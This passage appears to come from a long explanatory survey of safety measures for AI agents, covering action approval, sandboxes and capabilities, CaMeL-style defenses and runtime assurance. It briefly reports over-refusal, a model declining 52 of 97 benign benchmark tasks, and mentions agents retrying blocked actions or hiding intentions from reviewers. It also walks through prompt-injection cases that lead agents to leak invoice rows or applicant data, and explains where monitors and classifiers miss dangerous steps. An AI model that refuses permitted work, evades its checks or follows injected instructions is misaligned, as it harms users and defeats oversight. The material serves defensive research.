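A reviewer who reads only a command may also be unable to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, and that file could list the source code. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container, then gives a model a short report of the effects. It makes the changes permanent only if the model approves.

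The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, and 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. When a model approved commands after reading only the conversation and the command, harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it also had the report of effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Under auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval.

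Caper still approves actions one at a time, but it judges each by its result. This works only while the result stays inside the container, since Caper can't take back an email or a payment. A malicious tool could also behave well during the trial and do damage later.

### How misses accumulate

Simon Willison, a software developer who covered the tester study on his blog, pointed out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many actions the agent takes.

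Let q be the share of actions that are dangerous and β the check's miss rate. The probability that any one action is both dangerous and missed is qβ, so the probability that this doesn't happen is 1 − qβ. If actions are independent, the probability of getting through H of them without a miss is (1 − qβ)^H. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

Suppose that 1% of actions are dangerous. The probability of at least one miss is then:

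| Miss rate | 50 actions | 500 actions | 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, testers (Anthropic) | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 81%, auto mode on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 11%, auto mode in the tester study (Anthropic) | 5% | 42% | 99.6% |
| 1%, hypothetical | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Agents that work for longer therefore need better checks to stay equally safe. To keep the risk at 5%, a check that can miss 1% of dangerous actions over 500 steps can miss only about 0.1% over 5,000. Making dangerous actions rarer by the same factor helps just as much, because the risk over a given number of steps depends only on the product qβ.

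The 1% value for q is an assumption. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran within a sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer judged the other 720 and rejected 7. If those seven were the only dangerous actions, q would be 0.07%. The chance of missing a dangerous action in 500 actions would then fall to about 4% with an 11% miss rate, or 26% with the testers' miss rate. These estimates are rough because the reviewer may have rejected some harmless actions and missed some dangerous ones.

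The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster. If a classifier misreads "clean up the PR" once, it may misread it again a minute later. Suppose that dangerous actions come in groups of five and the classifier treats all five alike. With q at 1% and β at 11%, the chance of any miss in 500 actions drops from 42% to about 10%, but each failure involves five harmful actions, so the average number of misses stays at 0.55 per run.

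Retries can let more dangerous actions through. An agent that keeps attempting equivalent versions of a dangerous action gets up to three tries before auto mode prompts the user. If the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of the three would get through about 30% of the time. The instruction to look for a safer path is supposed to prevent such retries, and the figure would be lower if the classifier's judgements were correlated.

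*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) replaces independence with the weaker condition that each new safety-critical opportunity carries at least some fixed probability ε of a violation, whatever has happened so far. The probability of staying safe through n opportunities is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Only opportunities to do harm count toward n, so a long conversation about harmless matters adds no risk.

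### When harmless steps add up to harm

In all these calculations, every harm comes from a dangerous action that a perfect reviewer could have caught, but some harms involve no such action. *SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines these cases as traces in which each action is safe given its immediate context but the trace as a whole violates a safety property. For example, an agent may be allowed to read internal documents and to send emails, but if it reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email, it may leak them. In such a case q is zero, so the formula would give a risk of zero for a run that ends in a leak.

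Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and remember the original restriction.

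The researchers compared four versions of the approval screen. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the screen also gave the exact details of the tool call, they approved 43%. With the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events, they approved 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but linked them into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. With this version, participants approved 24%.

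Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final drop, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference included zero. Participants also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92% for the conventional prompt, and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with the linked statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

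Labelling each step right or wrong can still miss unsafe actions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an audit of long agent runs found 65 unsafe actions. The reference labels marked 54% of them as correct, and 75% of them were irreversible. A step can advance the task and still be unsafe, and the audit found most of the problems only by considering whole runs.

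### Where reviewing each action makes sense

At 33 seconds a decision, a reviewer would need more than four and a half hours to review 500 actions carefully. If only 7.2% of the actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer would make 36 decisions in about 20 minutes. Those 36 decisions are also fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

Action review is therefore most useful when a task has few consequential steps and a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose that moving a company's live database takes five such steps, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Without review, the chance that at least one does damage is 41%. A reviewer who misses 24% of dangerous steps, as Hossain's best-informed participants did, reduces that chance to 11%. If a mistake would destroy the only copy of the customer records, that reduction is well worth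 an hour of an expert's time.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on). It also acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Many practitioners already pay closer attention when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete data or to gain higher privileges.

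Even then, the reviewer has to understand the proposed step, which is harder when a more capable agent uses methods people don't know. The agent must also be honest about what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues don't present OpenAI's automated reviewer as protection against an agent that strategically hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a request that looks harmless.

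## How do sandboxes and capabilities limit what an agent can cause?

An agent that can't connect to a company's live database can't delete it, even if a reviewer approves every command. Limits on access therefore don't depend on anyone spotting the dangerous step. They come from computer security, where researchers have worked since the 1960s on how to safely run programs that nobody fully trusts.

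### Whose authority does a program use?

On most desktop computers, a program you start can use all your files. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Solitaire. It needs to draw in its window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a game, but it could also read your email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the operating system's rules. A coding agent that a developer starts in the ordinary way has the same access.

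Most operating systems keep an access-control list for each file, naming the users who may read or change it. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. The program doesn't specify which permission it is using. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished* and compare it to a keyless door that opens by itself for the right people.

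Norm Hardy's 1988 story of the "confused deputy" shows how a program can use its permissions for the wrong purpose even when every access-control list is correct. In the simplified version that Miller and colleagues tell, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) keeps billing records in a file called BILL. Users can also name a file to receive debugging output. If a user names BILL, the compiler overwrites the billing records, because it has permission to change that file even though the user does not.

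In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a system built on capabilities, a user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The user has no capability for BILL, so the trick would fail. The compiler would use its own capability to write bills and the user's to write debugging output.

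The Unix command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" copies one file to another, but it receives only the files' names, so it needs access to every file you might name. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the shell opens the two files first and passes only those to cat, which could do its job with access to nothing else. Giving a program only the authority its task requires is called the principle of least authority.

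An agent that follows a prompt injection is also a confused deputy, because it uses its user's authority on a target that an attacker chose. Capabilities make this easier to prevent but don't rule it out. An agent that holds one capability for the customer list and another for sending email can still combine them in a way its user never wanted.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority, which includes indirect effects. Suppose Alice can read a password file and Bob can't. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read it but not the permission. Anyone who checked only Bob's permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was safe from him.

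Authority is therefore closer to a bound on outcomes than permission is, because it covers effects however they come about. It also stays the same however much detail an overseer uses to describe the system. A shop's refund tool is a single permission for the agent and a chain of database changes and bank messages for the engineer who built it, but under both descriptions the agent can cause the customer to receive the money.

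An overseer can work out an agent's authority from a map of who can affect what. Take a coding agent that can change a project folder and call a package service, which fetches software libraries:

| From | Can directly affect |
|---|---|
| Agent | Project folder, package service |
| Package service | Shared library cache, internet |
| Shared library cache | Test server, which installs what is in the cache |
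| Release server | Customer database |

Let R₀ contain only the agent. To get from Rₖ to Rₖ₊₁, add everything that something in Rₖ can directly affect, and stop when nothing new appears:

- R₁ = agent, project folder, package service
- R₂ = R₁ plus the shared cache and the internet
- R₃ = R₂ plus the test server
- R₄ = R₃

The agent has permission to use two things and the authority to affect five. The customer database isn't one of the five, because no path leads to it from the agent. The calculation treats the internet as a single item, so if the release server accepted connections from the internet, the database would count too. If the owner replaced the service's internet connection with a fixed internal library store, the agent could no longer affect anything outside the company.

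In a pure capability system, a program can gain new access only from another program that already has that access and can communicate with it. The owner can therefore also use the map to rule out future access. If no path leads from a group of programs to Bob, no program in the group can pass him anything. Miller and colleagues use this to answer critics who thought capabilities would spread without control.

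The calculation can reliably rule out some effects, but it can only show that others might be possible, because it assumes that every program along the way might do anything its permissions allow. The package service, for example, might only download libraries from a list and never upload anything. The owner can get a tighter limit by accounting for that behavior, but the limit then depends on the service having no bugs. The map also has to be complete, and Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, which are hidden ways of communicating that the system's designers never intended.

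If a company switches to a more capable agent, the sandbox still allows the same actions, but the new agent may use more of them. A weak agent might only request libraries from the package service, while a stronger one might work out what else the service can do. A company that relied on the old agent's record would then underestimate the risk. In several incidents in 2026, agents turned out to have more authority than anyone had intended.

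### A sandbox for coding agents

Approval fatigue is one reason developers of coding agents turned to sandboxes. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025 and found that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list of approved ones. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent's commands and on every program they start, so the limits apply to a script even when a reviewer can't tell what it will do.

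Restricting only files or only the network would leave large gaps:

| Files the agent can use | Any internet address | Approved addresses only |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's files | It can send passwords anywhere | It can still damage any file, including ones that other programs rely on |
| Project folder only | It can send the project's code anywhere | It can damage the project and send its code to approved addresses |

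The network limit and the file limit each block paths that the other leaves open. With only a network limit, the agent could still change files that programs outside the sandbox read. Some of those programs have full internet access, so the map would again show a path from the agent to the internet. With only a file limit, the agent could send out anything it can read.

Coding agents also need to deliver their work, usually by sending it ("pushing") to a shared repository on a service such as GitHub. A developer's normal credentials would let the agent change every project the developer can change. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the real credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, including whether it pushes to the one branch (a separate line of changes) set aside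 for the session, and only then attaches the real credentials. The agent can fill that branch with bad code, but it can't overwrite the main version. However, if the company using the agent automatically publishes whatever arrives on the branch, the agent can also change the live website.

A similar arrangement lets owners take access back. Miller and colleagues describe how Alice could give Bob temporary access to Carol. She gives Bob a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. If Bob has shared the forwarder with Ted, Ted loses access at the same time.

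*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also applies this idea to data. When an agent reads an invoice, it receives a reference such as "INV_42" and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. It can propose sending INV_42 to a manager, but only a separate program can look up the real invoice and send it. That program requires an approval for the exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards makes the approval invalid. In tests with GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

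### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A sandbox that lets an agent send email may not control who receives it. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which addresses this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

CaMeL builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the actions, but never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material, but can't call tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model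 extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address. Software called an interpreter then runs the program line by line. An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no line that deletes files.

CaMeL's developers pointed out a flaw in Willison's original design. A malicious email could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as planned but send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension of the system, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. In the example, the address came from an email, so the policy could require it to be one the user already trusts, or ask the user.

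CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they work differently from Hardy's remedy. A classic capability gives its holder the right to act, while a CaMeL tag only supplies information to the policy that determines what is allowed.

The plan can contain choices, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder". Untrusted data can affect which choice the program makes, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write. Security researchers call this restriction control-flow integrity.

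### CaMeL's results

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, along with attacks planted in the material agents read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results for two models. Of 963 attacks on each model, one succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usefulness varied much more. CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini.

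Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran the same models with and without CaMeL. They used a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialized ones, and without CaMeL the tasks were about as hard as the originals. They turned off the policies that check tags, so the results reflect only the separation of plan from data:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
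|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 completed few tasks even without CaMeL because it refused 52 of the 97, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

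CaMeL reduced the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed by about half, but the reduction for GPT-5.5 was only about 15%. The trend isn't perfectly regular, but stronger models seem better at writing a complete plan in advance, so this loss should shrink as agents improve.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. Good models may still need such a defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that a large competition in which attackers adapted their methods found successful attacks against every leading model. CaMeL's separation of plan from data guarantees limits on which actions the agent can take, provided the interpreter works correctly, whereas the owner of an undefended GPT-5.5 can only predict that it will probably resist attacks.

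That guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several work together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a prompt injection, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider. This happened even though every agent ran CaMeL and kept to its own plan. When the agents passed instructions and data to each other separately, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

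### What Progent and other successors changed

CaMeL has to plan before it reads anything, so it can't carry out some ordinary requests. If a user asks an agent to do everything on Alice's emailed to-do list, the privileged model can't write the steps in advance because they depend on what the email contains.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read and plan as usual but limits which tool calls it can make. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

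Attackers could try to influence those proposals, so a separate program checks each one. If the proposed rules allow only tool calls that the current rules already allow, Progent adopts them automatically. Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can't grow without it. For example, Progent would automatically lower a refund limit from $100 to $50 but would need approval to raise it to $200. The check uses a solver, software that compares the rules by logic, so a persuasive email can't change the result.

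For Alice's to-do list, the first rules allow only a search for her email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post messages, and this change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent has no permission to send email and would need another approval to get it.

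On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% with the first set of rules and no updates, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would make far fewer decisions than with a prompt for every command.

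Odersky and colleagues check permissions before any code runs. Their agent writes its actions in a version of the programming language Scala that tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. The agent can apply a calculation to a secret document, for example, but the compiler rejects the code if that calculation could write to a file or contact the internet. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agents' output. Without this protection, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% with MiniMax M2.5.

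On AgentDojo, the Scala system and CaMeL each let through one attack out of 1,926. Neither consistently completed more tasks. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of office tasks and the Scala system 52.9%, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Scala system completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL almost none.

### What the limits cost

Someone has to decide what the agent may do and write it down correctly. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions, so he is nervous about ordinary users writing policies. Progent has a model write most of the rules, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees still depend on the hand-written policies being correct and complete. The Scala system needs about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus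 a few hundred for each new area of work. CaMeL needs a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model writes its program before any output exists.

Stricter policies also prevent more legitimate work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy that forbids any consequential action once it has read untrusted content, and 62.5% under a more selective policy based on where each piece of data came from. With only the benchmark's built-in defense, it completed 83.7%.

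Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose even more performance, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and about half of a typical plan consisted of alternatives the agent never used. The best models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

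Permissions also tend to outlive the tasks they were for. Suppose an agent does a different job each week, each job needs two new permissions, and nobody removes the old ones. After a year, the agent has 104 permissions but needs only two. Every leftover permission is another arrow on the access map, and connecting a new tool to any of them gives the agent more authority that nobody decided to grant.

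Designers can prevent this by making permissions expire. In the Scala system, access to a folder ends when the block of code that requested it finishes, and the compiler rejects code that would keep it longer. SecureClaw gives each data reference an expiry time and accepts each approval only once. An agent on a long task may have to ask for the same access repeatedly, which brings back some of the approvals that the sandbox was supposed to remove.

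### What a permission can't control

A permission limits which channels an agent may use, but doesn't ensure that what it sends through them is correct. In Progent's example, the final rules let the agent send Slack messages only to the user, but with any text. The message could contain an accurate summary, a mistaken one or a lie planted in an email. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to favor one product over another.

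In the one attack that got past the Scala system, a user asked for a hotel booking, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. No permission had failed, since the agent was meant to be able to show reviews to the user.

Harmless mistakes pass through in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The delegating agent had written its plan in advance and sometimes used the wrong data without noticing.

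CaMeL's tags narrow the gap, because a policy can depend on where a value came from and who may read it. Such a policy can stop a supplier from receiving the company's accounts but can't verify that the accounts are correct. Similarly, an agent with access only to a shop's refund tool could still refund the same order ten times, unless the shop also enforces an invariant on total refunds.

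## How can a system stay safe when its controller's next move is unknown?

A gate can enforce a refund limit by rejecting any call that exceeds it, because nothing gets worse while the agent looks for another option. But a car heading for a wall keeps moving when software rejects a steering command. Control engineers, who design the automatic systems in aircraft and power plants, therefore combine a limit with a way to return the system to safety. This method, called runtime assurance, doesn't require predicting what the main controller will do.

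### A simple backup for a complex controller

In computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system most of the time. A monitor tracks the system's state, and when a safety condition is at risk of being violated, a switch gives control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers, avionics and remote-controlled cars. It puts the monitor and the backup on a separate chip to protect against malware in the main controller.

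The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not how the main controller chooses its actions. The proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². A car at speed v with braking a needs v²/2a to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. If the wall is d meters away, the car's margin is

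h = d − v²/2a.

At 100 m from the wall, the margin h is 60 m. At 30 m it is −10 m, so the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent a crash. The safe set consists of the states where h is at least zero, and the backup can recover from any of them. Under full braking, each meter the car travels also shortens its stopping distance by a meter, so h stays constant and a car in the safe set stays there.

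The monitor has to act before h reaches zero, because brakes take time to respond. Suppose half a second passes between the monitor's last check and the start of braking. At a steady 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m in that time and then needs 40 m to stop. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s², the most the engine allows, the car covers 10.4 m and then needs 46.2 m to stop, so the monitor needs a margin of 16.6 m at its last check. It can calculate this margin from the engine's limit without predicting whether the controller will accelerate.

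The monitor also needs an accurate model of the brakes. On a wet road, where braking slows the car at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop. If the monitor's model used 5 m/s² and it braked 40 m from the wall, the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s. The designer could assume a wet road all year, but the car would then brake far too early on dry days.

Most systems have no simple formula for the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the state that the next command would produce, and allow the command only if the simulated recovery ends somewhere safe. A car's recovery can end with the car at rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its recovery might end in a safe circling path. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that such checks can even replace advance verification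 of the backup. The paper's system provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally produced unsafe commands.

### Control barriers and shields

A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and hard on the car. A control barrier function limits the main controller more gradually, by requiring that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero.

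If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). At 20 m/s with α = 0.5 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Limit on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | May accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | May hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Must brake at 5 m/s² |

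A filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. A larger α lets the car approach faster and brake later.

Filters are especially useful for policies that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise have to crash many times to learn not to. Researchers call this kind of filter a shield. For example, suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step. Its shield blocks any move that would leave it with fewer units than the number of steps back to the charger. With six units left and the charger five steps away, the robot may move closer but not farther away. The same limit applies to every route, so the robot can learn any route that stays within it, however strange.

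### The record of ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

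Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed "two recover" three times from another aircraft. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

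The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported in an older, undated count that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since 2014. This count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98% but don't define the measure.

Auto GCAS also had to avoid false alarms, since pilots can turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third among their requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used this timing to decide that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

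Even this backup isn't safe in every situation. It doesn't activate during landings or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the maneuver.

### Do software agents have a braking distance?

Physics limits how far an F-16 can travel in a second, but a software agent can delete a database in one call. The system can go from safe to ruined between two checks, without a gradual loss of safety margin that the monitor could detect. To prevent this, the monitor has to check each call before it runs, which brings back the problems of approving actions one at a time.

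The method fits better where harm builds up gradually. Suppose an agent runs cloud servers that cost $300 an hour, and an orderly shutdown takes two hours. The backup has to start while at least $600 of the budget remains, which is the agent's braking distance. If the agent could double the number of servers between checks, the monitor would have to start the backup at $1,200 or more. A permission that caps how many servers the agent may start per hour can help by limiting how quickly its rate of spending rises. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar test to high-level driving commands. It checks whether a command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, whereas earlier work focused on dangers such as collisions.

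An agent also needs a fallback that works. Stopping the agent is fine while it is drafting a report, but stopping it halfway through moving a live database could lock customers out. The overseer might be able to restore the old database instead, if someone prepared for that in advance.

### Teaching a guardrail to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, adapt safety filters to language-model agents. They object that most guardrails only refuse, which does not help a car that is already heading for an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that receives a text description of the situation. It estimates how close to failure the agent will come if it does everything possible to stay safe:

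V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

If V is negative, no policy can prevent failure. If the agent's proposed action would make recovery impossible, ReGuard substitutes its own.

In a simulated shop, for example, an agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. A $200 cart is therefore in the safe set only if its five most expensive items cost more than $150 in total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, a much larger model. Similar small models without the safety training succeeded with four or five.

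Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard steer a simulated car around obstacles. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached the goal in 39.5% of runs, while a controller with direct access to the simulator's true state reached it in 85.2%. ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover, detecting only 56% of the actions that led to states from which its own fallback couldn't recover.

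The same guardrail also raised the success rates of three driving agents without retraining. Like a Simplex monitor, it estimates what the fallback can still achieve, so it doesn't need to predict each agent's behavior.

A more conventional guardrail learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and it helped little even with a recovery policy. By the time a crash was one step away, it was often too late to recover. A monitor therefore has to account for how much time its recovery policy needs.

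ReGuard has a failure rate of 18.8%, so its protection falls far short of the braking car's guarantee. It also learns which actions end badly from a simulator, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent work have no reliable simulator.

### ProbGuard's forecasts

Another option is to predict the agent itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) records runs of an agent and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts follows another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

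Suppose a household agent must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes. In the kitchen with the stove on, it turns the stove off half the time and walks out half the time. After walking out, it returns in time 80% of the time. If p is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and q the probability from outside, then p = 0.5 + 0.5q and q = 0.8p. This gives p ≈ 0.83 and q ≈ 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would step in when the agent leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it would step in as soon as the stove is on, so the agent could never cook without interruption.

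Tests by Wang and colleagues on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, show the same trade-off:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but they work only if the agent takes notice of them.

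The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. In all seven dangerous scenarios, ProbGuard warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead, whereas the car in the earlier example takes four seconds to stop. At a threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run.

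Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy would take between 185 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task and the type of guarantee. They used 30 per scenario. Even with enough runs, the guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. If the agent is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, and none of the facts is about phone calls, the probabilities will be wrong.

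ProbGuard makes no assumption about how an agent chooses its actions, but it learns their probabilities from that agent's past behavior. If the owner switches to a more capable model that uses new methods, those probabilities may no longer apply. A Simplex monitor avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on how the controller behaves.

### Blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm

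A gate could also estimate the probability that a proposed action will lead to harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. But several theories of how the world works may fit the data and still disagree about the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates could give the correct one too little weight.

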